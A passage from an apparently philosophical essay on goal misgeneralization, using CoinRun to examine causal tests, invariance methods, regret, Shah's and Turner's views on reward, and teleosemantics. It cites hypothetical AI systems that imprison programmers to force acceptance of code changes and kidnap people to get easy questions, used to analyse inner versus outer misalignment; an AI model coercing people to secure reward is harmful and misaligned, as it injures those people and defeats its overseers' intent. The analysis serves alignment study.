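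In an example with this structure from Simon's paper, groups of female employees with more married members had more absences from work. The correlation nearly vanished among groups who did the same amount of housework, just as the one between marriage and candy vanished among people of the same age. Simon still considered the correlation genuine, because marriage led to housework, which led to absence. Since the correlations behave similarly in the two examples, he needed assumptions about what causes what to distinguish them. In CoinRun, contact with the coin is the intermediate step, as housework is in Simon's example.

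An agent that runs right, toward the end of the level, can still get the coin more than half of the time when coins are placed at random. *CoinRun* describes an agent, trained as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs, that got the coin in 59.13 percent of such levels. It didn't seek out the coin, and after passing it, the agent kept moving right. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

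The usual fix is to count only direct causes. Once the character has touched the coin, being at the end of the level makes no difference to the reward, so touching the coin is part of the task and reaching the end isn't. This restores the verdict, but reaching the end now looks like a means rather than a by-product. The keys in Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests have the same status. In a level with too few keys, removing one lowers the highest possible reward, so nobody would call keys a spurious cue there, but they aren't what anybody would call the goal. Surplus keys are useless, much as the end of the level is when the coin is elsewhere.

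Whether a cause counts as "direct" also depends on how finely the steps are divided. Between the contact and the reward, a program of this kind has to detect that two shapes overlap, record that the character has the coin and add 10 to a total. If someone held that record fixed, contact would not affect the reward. On the strictest reading, the task would be to get the program to make the record, which nobody intends. People sensibly stop at contact because it is the last step that looks like something to do in the game, but the causal graph doesn't single out that step.

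### The collision and the picture

The code checks whether two objects collide and whether one of them has the type "coin". It doesn't check what the coin looks like. The yellow disc on the screen is a *sprite*, a small picture that the program draws wherever the object is. Suppose a programmer swaps two sprites, so that the program draws the coin as a crate and a crate as a coin. The character then earns 10 for touching what looks like a crate and nothing for touching the yellow disc.

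Changing only the coin's appearance doesn't change the reward, so under the causal test, looking like a coin is as spurious as being at the end of the level. Few people would accept this. If an agent crossed a level with swapped sprites and went straight for the yellow disc, most observers would say that it was trying to do the right thing and that the game had misled it, and hardly anyone would say that it had learned the wrong goal.

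A defender can explain this by distinguishing a goal from the signs an agent uses to find it. The agent sees only pixels, so it has to recognize coins by something visible, and yellowness is a good sign of a coin. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) similarly assumes that causation in photographs holds between the things photographed, not between pixels, and that patterns in the image can at best stand in for those things.

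This is a reasonable account of yellowness, but it fits the end of the level equally well. In training, the end wall was also a perfect sign of where the coin was. Neither the wall nor the yellow picture directly causes the reward. The program ties each to the coin by one rule, the wall by the rule that places the coin and the picture by the rule that draws it. If following the yellow picture is a way of pursuing coins and following the wall is a wrong goal, the causes of the reward don't explain why.

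The causal test helps even less in the maze with the yellow line. If the reward code there also checks an object's type, the line's colour and shape are both just parts of a picture. Both are therefore spurious, and the test gives no reason to prefer the red line to the yellow gem.

### A setting or a law

These cases all turn on which rules of the program an intervention may override. The original reward code gives the following results.

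| Change to a training level | Where the reward is afterwards | What stops predicting it |
|---|---|---|
| Move the coin, leave the wall | At the coin | Reaching the end |
| Move the wall after the coin is in place | At the coin | Reaching the end |
| Lengthen the level before placing the coin | At the new end, with the coin | Nothing |
| Swap the pictures of coin and crate | At the apparent crate | Looking like a coin |

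Someone who accepts the first row as a fair test but rejects the last must think that "the coin is at the end" is a setting, which can be changed without changing the game, and that "coins look like coins" is closer to a law of the game's world. Most people probably think so. But both are determined by lines of code, and both were always true in the original game.

Shah and colleagues made the coin's position a setting by modifying CoinRun so that they could choose the range of positions where the coin might appear. The original game had no such option. It would be odd if their edit had changed what the task had been for agents trained years earlier. It would also be odd if a rule counted as a mere setting just because somebody could edit it, since people can edit every rule in a program, including the one that determines what earns reward.

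Arjovsky and colleagues need to make a decision of this kind too. They start from a very wide set of possible circumstances, including switching off the Sun, and then restrict it to *valid* interventions. An intervention is valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the average value of the target unchanged given its direct causes, and keeps the remaining noise within bounds. If the target is the reward, moving coins, repainting walls and swapping sprites are valid interventions, but changing the line of code that gives reward for contact with a coin is not.

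This restriction makes sense because anyone who wants to know what causes the reward has to keep the reward's own rule fixed. Otherwise there is nothing stable to study. But asking that question is a choice, and the designer of obstacle courses, who used a coin to mark the finish, would ask a different one. She might replace the coin with a light beam across the end of the level and regard the result as the same task with a better detector. For her, "reward comes at the finish" is the fixed rule and the coin can change. If she varies the detector and keeps the finish, the coin stops predicting reward.

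By the causal test, she is wrong about her own agent's task. A designer whose code gave a reward of 10 for touching one particular crate because of a typing error would also be wrong. Touching that crate would cause reward, so the test would count it as part of the task and could not classify the reward as a mistake. The test reliably identifies what the reward function rewards. Treating that as the task assumes that the code defines the task, which is easy to assume in CoinRun because almost everyone agrees with what the code rewards.

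### Learning the cause from training levels

If the code determines what the task is, the agent, which can't read the code, would have to work out from training that contact causes the reward. Several methods aim to separate causes from spurious cues using data alone. Langosco and colleagues suggest that one family of these methods, which learns *invariant predictors* across diverse training environments, might help an agent learn the true cause of its reward.

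Invariant risk minimization, proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, belongs to this family. They observe that researchers usually shuffle their data, which destroys information about how correlations differ between sources. Their method keeps the sources apart as separate *environments* and looks for features whose relation to the target is the same in all of them. In their first example, $X_1$ is random, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus a little more noise, so $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ multiplies $X_1$ by 1 in both environments. The best prediction from $X_2$ multiplies $X_2$ by about 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second, and this difference shows that $X_2$ is the spurious feature.

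In general, a model extracts some representation $\Phi(X)$ from its input $X$, and a classifier $w$ makes a prediction from that. The representation is acceptable if a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

where $R^e$ is here the average error in environment $e$ and not a reward. Among the acceptable representations, the method picks the one with the lowest total error.

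Arjovsky and colleagues tested a practical approximation of this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. They labelled each digit by whether it was 5 or higher, then flipped a quarter of the labels. They coloured the digits so that colour matched the resulting labels in 80 percent of cases in one training environment, 90 percent in the other, and only 10 percent in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour, so its accuracy was 87.4 percent in training but 17.1 percent in the test. With the new method, the figures were 70.8 and 66.9 percent, against a maximum of 75 percent for any invariant model.

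The method worked because colour matched the label at different rates in the two environments, 80 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. If the rate had been 90 percent in both, invariant risk minimization would have favoured colour, because colour would have met the condition and predicted the label better than the digit did. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point more generally when they note that two random halves of one dataset don't count as diverse environments.

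The original CoinRun levels are an extreme case of this. One could sort them into environments by length, number of obstacles or seed. In every environment, the reward is 10 if the character touches the coin and 0 otherwise, and the same is true of reaching the end of the level. A classifier based on either feature makes no errors in any environment, so the method gives no basis for choosing the coin over the end of the level.

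Arjovsky and colleagues' main theorem has a condition that rules this case out. It requires the training environments to differ enough, which they express by demanding that, for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^eX^{e\top}\big]x-\mathbb{E}\big[X^e\epsilon^e\big]$$

from the different environments span a space of more than a certain dimension, which is never below zero. Here $\epsilon^e$ is the noise in the target. Let $X=(T,E)$ and take $x=(1,-1)$. Since $T=E$ in every training level, $XX^{\top}x=X(T-E)=0$, and there is no noise in the reward. Every vector is then zero, they span a space of dimension zero, and the condition fails no matter how many environments there are. At the end of their paper, an imaginary graduate student suggests treating the episodes of a reinforcement-learning agent as environments. That would help only if the coin were away from the end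 in some of them.

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, state that learners in general need training data that includes cases where the spurious correlation fails. They generated artificial data with two yes-or-no labels, one of which influences the other, and trained networks to predict the first without relying on traces of the second. A small share of the examples came from interventions that set the second label independently. On the easiest task, 1 percent was enough for one form of training, and even ordinary training did well until the share fell to about that level. Harder tasks needed more. The share was always above zero, so these results show how few interventions can be enough to separate the two labels, but they don't cover training with none, as with CoinRun's original generator.

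Another approach asks people for the missing information. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, assume that an analyst has named something, $Z$, that shouldn't affect the predictions. If $X(z)$ is what the input would have been with $Z$ set to $z$, a predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ when

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z,z'.$$

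A program that predicts how helpful readers will find a product review might have to give the same answer for "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!".

Researchers rarely have both versions of an input, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that they can check in ordinary data from a single environment. The right condition depends on the causal structure. If the input causes the label and some hidden factor affects both the label and $Z$, the predictions must be independent of $Z$. If the label causes the input, the predictions must be independent of $Z$ among cases with the same label. Training then penalizes violations. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues added a meaningless marker to common words like "the" and "a" and correlated it with review scores. When they trained with the condition that matched the causal structure, flipping the marker changed only 1.4 percent of the predictions.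 Training with the other condition left at least 2.8 percent changing and reduced accuracy considerably.

In CoinRun, the nearest thing to such a predictor is a program that estimates reward from what is on the screen. Let $Z$ be whether the character is at the end. $Z$ and the reward always coincide in training, so predictions that are independent of $Z$ are also independent of the reward, which makes the predictor useless. The other condition compares cases that have the same reward but differ in $Z$. There are no such cases, so even a predictor that detects only whether the character is at the end satisfies it. Veitch and colleagues' result on when an invariant predictor is also the best one in the worst case requires *overlap*, meaning that each value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label, and the original CoinRun levels don't meet this requirement.

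Even with overlap, the method wouldn't identify the end as the spurious feature. The analyst specifies this by choosing $Z$, and an analyst who chose the coin instead would get a predictor that ignores coins. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that whether a given dependence is spurious is "a problem-specific judgement".

More recent work automates part of that judgement. In *UNMASK*, a language model proposes surface patterns in a text dataset, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false, and statistical tests keep those associated with a particular label. *UNMASK* then checks whether each pattern misleads the classifier on examples that contain it but have a different label. Finally, a language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing their meaning, and the change in the classifier's output shows how much it depends on the pattern. Of ten patterns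 that passed the earlier steps on a dataset of sentence pairs, the editing step confirmed nine for a network called BERT but only six for RoBERTa, another network trained on the same data.

*UNMASK* could not test whether reaching the end of a CoinRun level is a spurious cue. Reaching the end comes with the reward in every training level, so the group of misleading examples would be empty. *UNMASK* also has an optional filter that drops any pattern found in nearly all the examples of a label, because such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. The filter would drop both the end of the level and the coin, since both accompany the reward every time.

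### Green balls and small balls

Training data can't reveal which of two perfectly correlated features causes the reward, but there may still be a fact about which one does. Philosophers of biology have similarly argued over whether natural selection can favour one of two traits that always occur together, and one example in that debate is a toy.

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober describes a toy made of a closed tube divided by discs, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom and balls of several sizes inside. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are also the only green ones, reach the bottom. Sober says that there was *selection of* green balls, because they ended up at the bottom, but *selection for* small size, because their size let them through. The colour made no difference. A small red ball would have passed and a large green one would have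 stuck, although the toy contains neither.

If this is right, a process can favour one of two traits that always occur together, and how the process works determines which one. CoinRun's reward function resembles the discs in this respect. It checks for contact with the coin, so it would have withheld the reward from a character that reached the end of the level without touching the coin, even though that never happened in training.

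Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a cognitive scientist, reject the distinction for natural selection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They argue that when two traits always occur together in a population, the same animals survive whichever trait is supposed to matter. A breeder can select for one of the traits by having it in mind, which nature can't do. A general law about which traits lead to success could also separate the two, because it would cover cases where they occur apart, even if those cases never arise. But they think there are no such laws, because what helps an animal depends on everything else about it and its surroundings. They are not persuaded by the toy, since we know how its discs work and the theory of natural selection offers no comparable blueprint.

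Sober replied in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010) that two perfectly correlated traits can still have different effects. A biologist can find out which one matters by breaking the correlation in an experiment or studying the mechanism, and neither method requires a general law about success or a mind directing selection. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher replied similarly in *Misunderstanding Darwin* (2010). Dark peppered moths became common in sooty English woods because birds overlooked them. If the genes for dark wings had also produced a useless trait, that trait would have spread too, but it wouldn't have protected the moths from birds.

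This reply seems right to most philosophers who have written about the dispute, and the objection is weaker still in CoinRun because the design is written down. Anyone can read the reward code and see that it gives reward for touching the coin. CoinRun's reward also had a designer, though what the designer intended is a question for the intent test.

The parallel supports the coin less than it first seems to, because greenness plays no part in getting a ball through the discs, whereas running to the end is how the character touches the coin. A better comparison is one of Fodor's own cases, the polar bear, which selection might have favoured for being white or for matching its surroundings. In the Arctic, a bear matches its surroundings by being white, so there is no need to choose between the two. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's tendency to run right caused its success in training as surely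 as contact with the coin did, so training selected both for touching coins and for running right.

Training strengthens the tendencies in an agent that led to reward, rather than selecting among features of the level such as coins and walls. An agent that looks for coins and an agent that looks for the end of the level both touch the coin in every training level, so training can strengthen either tendency. Knowing what causes the reward therefore doesn't tell us which one the agent has learned, just as knowing that a sieve sorts balls by size doesn't tell us what the balls that pass through are made of.

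The five-cell corridor shows that answering one of the two questions may not answer the other. Code that rewards touching the coin and code that rewards reaching cell 4, the end of the corridor, produce identical agents when run with the same random seeds. In Sober's terms, the first training run selects for touching the coin and the second for reaching cell 4, but both agents will do the same thing in the changed level, whether they climb to the ledge or run underneath it.

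## Whether the agent has fallen short of its reward function

Two identical agents can receive very different rewards for the same run. Suppose one agent is trained in the corridor with the coin goal and another with the end goal, and both learn to run to the end. In the changed level, the first receives no reward and the second receives the most reward any policy could. If the first agent did something wrong, it did so by taking the same steps that were right for the second.

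Whether that agent has fallen short depends on which rewards are used to judge it. It has a regret of 0 on the reward signal it received in training, because it collected every reward the training levels offered and took the shortest route. Its regret is 0.81 when the reward function is applied to the changed level. If the experimenters leave the reward code running during a test, it will produce zeros, but no training algorithm uses them, so the network does not change.

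Researchers who say that an agent has fallen short usually have the reward function in mind. In a footnote that contrasts goal misgeneralization with badly chosen rewards, Langosco and colleagues write that misgeneralizing models "score poorly on the training reward". Elsewhere in the paper they assume that the policy earns high reward in training, so "training reward" here has to mean the reward function from training, applied to the test levels. The claim is true on that reading, but readers could easily conclude that the agent did badly at what it was trained to do.

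### Agents and devices

Under the same paper's formal definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and if, on average, its paths there look more like those of a goal-directed *agent* than those of an unoptimized *device*. A device is a fixed policy that need not be good at anything.

To make the comparison, an observer calculates the probability of a path $\tau$ in two ways:

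$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

The sum on the left runs over possible reward functions. For each one, the observer estimates the probability that something pursuing it would take this path, and weights that by the prior probability $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The sum on the right does the same for possible devices. The policy looks goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the larger of the two.

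In the corridor example, suppose the observer considers only the coin goal and the end goal, with equal priors. An agent takes the best action for its goal with probability 0.9 and each of the other two with probability 0.05. The only device considered picks among the three actions at random. In the changed level, the end-runner moves right four times. The probability of that path is about 0.656 under the end goal and 0.002 under the coin goal, so it is about 0.33 under the agent mixture. Under the device, it is $1/81$, or about 0.012. The path is therefore about 27 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device. If an agent produced the path, the observer can be more than 99 percent sure that its goal was the end.

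The coin-seeker moves right twice and jumps, which is about 10 times as probable under the agent mixture, so it also passes as an agent. The condition about low reward separates the two policies, but the observer can't check it without choosing a reward function. The end-runner has misgeneralized if the goal is the coin, and the coin-seeker has if the goal is the end.

Langosco and colleagues ran a calculation of this kind in a grid world where the candidate goals were to reach any one of the accessible squares. They compared four policies:

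| What the policy does | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts from a new place | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal from any start, wherever the goal is | 0.9999 |

The calculation is meant to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill, and it correctly singles out the policy that gets stuck. It gives the same score to the policy that goes to the wrong square and the one that always goes to the right square. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful priors over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they relied on watching what the agent did.

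Read literally, the definition also includes some policies that are not at fault. If the ledge with the coin is too high to reach, the end-runner still heads purposefully for cell 4 and gets a reward of 0, so it satisfies both conditions. But its regret is 0, because no policy could have done better. Langosco and colleagues avoided this problem in practice by placing the coins only where the character could reach them.

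### Capable of the intended goal

Shah and colleagues add a condition that deals with the unreachable coin. They define goal misgeneralization without reward functions or mixtures, using two notions that apply to any trained model. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view what it already does, without tuning, as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs in a test setting when

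- the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires,
- its behaviour isn't consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

No policy can reach a coin on a ledge that is too high, so the end-runner lacks the required capability and its run to cell 4 doesn't meet the definition. On the lower ledge, the run does meet it if a little extra training would teach the agent to jump for the coin. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and people can disagree about how little training counts as "quickly", but the account provides a way to attribute a failure to what the agent pursues rather than to a lack of skill.

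The intended goal comes from a scoring function that the designers supply. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals can fit a model's behaviour in one setting, as the coin goal and the end goal do in the training corridor. In the changed level, the behaviour of an agent that runs to the end fits only the end goal. Calling this misgeneralization means applying the designers' scoring function to a level where the agent never received a score.

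In some of their other experiments, the agent falls short of its reward function more clearly. In one, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and repeatedly received negative rewards. It would usually have earned 0 or 1 by doing nothing or moving at random.

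Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent receives its past rewards as part of its observations, so its input at every step contained evidence that it was on the wrong course. It could have taken the first penalty as a reason to stop following and explore. It never needed to do this in training, so it is unclear how much to expect of it, but it is reasonable to say that it ignored available information. A CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level can see the coin it passes under, but nothing in its input indicates that the coin matters more than the end.

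In another of their environments, the distinction between the two comparisons almost disappears. An agent earns reward by chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent keeps learning for as long as it acts, so there is no separate test. At first, chopping faster always earns more reward, because the agent is too unskilled to do lasting damage. Then it learns to cut down nearly all the trees, and its rewards collapse for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. The rewards it actually received were lower than it could have earned, and they eventually corrected its behaviour, so we can tell that it fell short without imagining what the reward function would have given.

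A language model can also fall short of an instruction. Shah and colleagues asked Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as $x+y-3$ by asking the user for the unknown values. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. When they gave it $6+2$, it asked, "What's 6?" The examples left open whether it should always ask a question first, just as the CoinRun levels left open where to go. But the prompt also told Gopher to provide the value once it knew all the variables, so Gopher, unlike the end-runner, went against an instruction in its input.

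### Rewards that nobody gave

Except in cases like the trees, whether the agent has fallen short depends on rewards that nobody gave in training. Rohin Shah, the first author of the capability-based definition, has argued elsewhere that these rewards are often undetermined. He was criticizing the familiar division between *outer misalignment*, where the reward fails to capture what the designers wanted, and *inner misalignment*, where the system doesn't match its reward.

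Shah describes an AI system that proposes changes to computer programs. Human programmers review each change, and the system is rewarded when they accept it. Throughout training, they accept only useful changes. After deployment, the system imprisons people and forces them to accept useless ones. The training rewards are consistent with two objectives. If the objective was to write changes that programmers judge to be useful, the system has departed from it, and the failure is inner misalignment. The failure is outer misalignment if the objective was only to get changes accepted, since the system is doing that very well. Shah concludes that one has to stipulate what rewards people "would have" given in the new situation before classifying the failure.

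He makes an exception for CoinRun because its reward is a program, and there is little dispute about what it means to run the same program on a level with the coin somewhere else. The exception seems justified for a reward of this kind. The code returns a value even on a level with no coin, where it gives 0 to everything, so every policy has a regret of 0. With a human judge, there is no guarantee that every new level can be scored. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a forum discussion of the same terms, includes the remark that some ways of giving rewards may not apply to new circumstances at all.

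A commenter disagreed with Shah about the difficulty, writing that people can often find out what the reward would have been by querying the reward function or asking the human judges. The problem, in the commenter's view, is that a reward nobody gave in training had no causal influence on the model, so it makes no sense to use it to classify what the model does.

People can be asked what reward they would give in a hypothetical situation. DeepMind (2019) describes a systematic way to do this. A program generates hypothetical behaviour, users label it with rewards, and a neural network learns to predict their labels. Only then do the researchers train an agent on the predicted rewards. Because the behaviour is hypothetical, people can judge a dangerous situation without anyone causing it. But once their answers are used to train the agent, they count as rewards that were actually given. Asking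 the same question after training has finished does not change the agent.

The causal claim is also right. Suppose a programmer edits the CoinRun code the day after training ends, so that it rewards reaching the end of the level instead of the coin. The agent's regret in levels with moved coins would drop to almost nothing, even though the agent hasn't changed. It runs past coins for the same reason before and after the edit, so the hypothetical rewards can't be part of the explanation.

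*Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes a way of drawing the distinction that respects this point. It sorts misbehaviour by whether the cause was incorrect training rewards or the learner's *inductive biases*, its tendencies to generalize in some ways and not others. On this scheme, CoinRun is a case of inductive bias, since every reward in training was correct. *Reward Function Design* similarly reserves "outer misalignment" for reward functions that reward behaviour immediately contrary to what the programmer intended, or penalize behaviour the programmer wanted. Neither happened in CoinRun's training. The designer of obstacle courses, who used the coin only to mark the finish, would agree that each reward was correct.

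However, both schemes start from behaviour that somebody has already identified as bad. The obstacle-course designer could fully accept that inductive biases caused the agent's behaviour and still say that it is what she wanted. Calling it misbehaviour to run past the coin requires a standard that covers levels where the coin has been moved, and the rewards in training don't supply one.

One reply to the commenter's objection is that a standard can apply to something it did not cause. Suppose a carpenter cuts a shelf by eye, and it later turns out to be five centimetres too short for an alcove. The shelf is too short even though the alcove played no part in the cutting. Similarly, the end-runner falls short of the coin goal in the changed level, even though this reward function never gave it a 0 for running to cell 4.

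A shelf that is too short for one alcove may fit another perfectly, so whether the carpenter made a mistake depends on whether anyone gave him the measurements or told him which alcove the shelf was for. Similarly, an agent that runs to the end of the level falls short of the goal of getting the coin but fully meets the goal of reaching the end, and nothing in its training indicated which goal would later serve as the standard. The agent is unsuitable for a buyer who wants coins, but to say that it made a mistake, we need a reason why getting the coin was already its standard.

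*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* treats this as a question of responsibility. Its example is a question-answering system that kidnaps people to make them ask it easy questions. The designers could have included a penalty for kidnapping in the reward function, but one might expect the training process to produce a system that avoids kidnapping without that penalty. The post recommends that designers decide in advance what the reward function has to cover and what they are leaving to the training process.

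For CoinRun, dividing responsibility between the designers and the training process would look odd either way. If the designers are responsible for including levels with moved coins, the fault lies with the level generator. If they rely on the training process to establish that coins matter, the training data can't provide that information. Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "unavoidable" in their CoinRun and maze environments if the learner's biases don't match the intended behaviour. A learner with different biases might have gone for the coin, but it would have been lucky to be designed with those biases and no better at using the rewards.

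### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. In his view, reward isn't a target that the agent receives, and a reward function doesn't express how good each outcome is. He considers the textbook description of an agent's job as maximizing reward mistaken for trained agents. That description might suggest that the coin goal was the agent's standard all along.

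The arithmetic of a simple training algorithm shows what he means. In the basic version of the *policy gradient* method, each episode changes the network's weights $w$ by an amount proportional to

$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it took, and $\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability the network gave that action. The gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make the action more likely, and $G_t$, the discounted reward from that step onward, determines the size of the change. When an untrained agent first happens to move right four times in the training corridor, the values of $G_t$ are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and each move to the right becomes somewhat more likely.

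The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. The network doesn't receive the rule that produced the reward. In CoinRun, the network that chooses the actions doesn't receive the number either, since its only input is an image. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimization, a more elaborate method in the same family that uses the critic's estimates. Turner explicitly applies his argument to this family.

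Turner argues that if the rewarded goal is always the only red object in sight, training that favours agents for getting reward favours them equally for reaching red objects. This closely fits CoinRun, where an agent that learned to run to the right was reinforced exactly as the procedure prescribes. If Turner is right, the agent could not fall short of the coin goal by its own standards, and calling it a failed coin-seeker describes the designer's disappointment.

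Critics think Turner overstated his case. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems plan by searching through possible futures and comparing their rewards. Even when a learned network guides the search, its estimates derive from reward, and further training corrects them when they are wrong. Turner has replied that a system does optimize reward if it works mostly by explicit search with reward as the criterion, but that many systems that use some search don't fit that description.

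In the corridor, a planner that could run the coin goal's code on imagined paths would try "right, right, jump" in the changed level, see a reward of 1 and take that path. The reward function would be part of the planner, so if a bug made it run to cell 4 instead, it would be fair to say it had failed at its own task. But a planner that had to learn a model of the rewards from the training corridor could have learned either "1 for touching the coin" or "1 for entering cell 4". It would search just as thoroughly and might still run under the ledge. The correction Gwern describes wouldn't help, because it comes from further rewards, and every reward in the training corridor fits both models.

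In 2022 Turner argued that training would be unlikely to reinforce thoughts about reward, because agents would have no such thoughts early on. By 2025 he had conceded that language models learn about reward from text before any reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a habit of seeking it. He now considers reward-seeking agents more likely than he did in 2022, though he still maintains that reward isn't by definition a target. The concession doesn't affect the CoinRun agent, which started with no knowledge of reward.

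An agent can be designed so that reward is evidence about its target. Slides by de Font Reaulx contrast this design with the standard one, in which reward both teaches the agent and is its target. In the alternative, a hidden quantity $\theta$ determines what is valuable, and rewards are observations of it. Such an agent could collect every reward and still fall short of its target, because it could be wrong about $\theta$. In CoinRun, $\theta$ might be "coins are valuable" or "finishing is valuable", and the agent's error, if it made one, would be a false belief about its target. The actual CoinRun agent has no such structure, and nothing in the policy gradient formula corresponds to $\theta$.

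### The frog and the pellet

Turner's argument leaves open another way the end-runner might have erred. An eye or a heart can fail without having been told what to do, because it has a function. Perhaps the end-runner likewise malfunctions when it runs past a coin, because some part of it fails to do what training shaped it to do.

Philosophers have explored this idea using the example of a frog, which flicks its tongue at small dark things that move across its field of view. In the ponds where frogs evolved, such things were mostly flies. When an experimenter throws small dark pellets past a frog, it snaps at those too and swallows them. If the frog's detector is there to find small dark moving things, it has worked perfectly, though it seems natural to say that the frog has mistaken a pellet for a fly. Langosco and colleagues did to the CoinRun agent roughly what this experimenter does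 to the frog.

*Teleosemantics*, also called biosemantics, appeals to what natural selection favoured the detector for to settle such cases. As L'Hôte (2009) explains, its main attraction is that it allows for misrepresentation. If the detector's function is to detect flies, its state is in error when a pellet triggers it. A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it would have trouble accounting for this error, since pellets cause the frog's state as surely as flies do. However, supporters of teleosemantics disagree about what the frog's detector is for.

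Fred Dretske, in *Misrepresentation* (1986), doubted that a simple creature's detector has a function precise enough for error. His main example was a bacterium that contains tiny magnets called magnetosomes. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull it along the Earth's magnetic field, down into the low-oxygen water it needs to survive. If someone moves the bacterium to the southern hemisphere, the magnets lead it up towards oxygen and death. One can say that they misrepresent where the oxygen is, or that they correctly indicate the direction of the field and the bacterium is unlucky. Dretske thought that a definite answer requires a creature that has several ways of detecting the same thing and can learn new ones. If a creature uses a changing set of cues to find flies, then flies are what the cues have in common.

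By this standard, the frog makes no clear mistake, and neither does the end-runner, whose network is fixed once training stops. Giving the agent more cues during training wouldn't necessarily help. It could learn to use the wall, the yellow disc and a sound that plays near the coin, but all of these would be linked to both the coin and the end of the level.

Dretske also had an account of learning, which is closer to how a CoinRun agent comes about. In Stich's summary, an internal state $C$ indicates some condition $F$, and through conditioning $C$ comes to cause a movement $M$ because it indicates $F$. $C$ then has the function of indicating $F$, and so represents $F$. Stich notes that Dretske required the account to make sense of misrepresentation. For the end-runner, $C$ might be a pattern of activity that responds to open ground on the right, and $M$ is running. During training, $C$ indicated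 equally reliably that a coin lay ahead and that the end lay ahead. The word "because" may favour the coin, since touching it triggered the reward. But code that rewarded the end would have created the same link between $C$ and $M$, so what $C$ indicates doesn't determine whether $F$ is the coin or the end.

Ruth Millikan gives a firmer answer in *Biosemantics* (1989), where she looks at what uses a signal rather than what produces it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter on the approach, illustrates the distinction with monkeys, which run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. On its account, the listeners' behaviour determines what a call means, and the call is true in the circumstances where that behaviour helps them survive. In the frog, the tongue and stomach use the detector's signal, and swallowing things has helped frogs only when the things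 were food. The signal therefore means something like "frog food here", and is false when a pellet triggers it. Likewise, according to the lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, she takes the bacterium's magnets to indicate the direction away from oxygen rather than north.

Millikan's approach supports the charge that the end-runner is making an error. The part of the network that presses the button for running uses the signal from the part that detects open ground. In training with the coin goal, running right led to reward because it brought the character to a coin. The signal therefore means, roughly, that running right leads to the coin, which is false in the changed level.

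The verdict depends on what explained the rewards the agent received, which is the kind of fact Sober's toy illustrates. Because it does not depend on hypothetical rewards, it adds something to the charge that the agent scores 0 in the changed level. The verdict also differs between the twins described at the start of this section. The agent trained on the end goal has the same network as its twin, but its past success depended on reaching cell 4, so its signal is still true when it passes under the ledge. Some people will find it absurd that only one of two identical agents is in error when both do the same thing. Millikan accepts such consequences because she ties functions to history, not to present structure.

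The frog wants food and has misidentified a pellet. By analogy, the end-runner has the right goal and a false indication of where the coin is, which doesn't quite fit the usual claim that it learned the wrong goal. Millikan's account may remove the distinction between a wrong goal and a false indication for agents this simple. The lecture notes describe the bacterium's signal as both directing action and describing the world, with no separate belief and goal. If the end-runner's signal is like that, we can say that it misfires in the changed level, but not whether it is wrong about where the coin is or about what to pursue.

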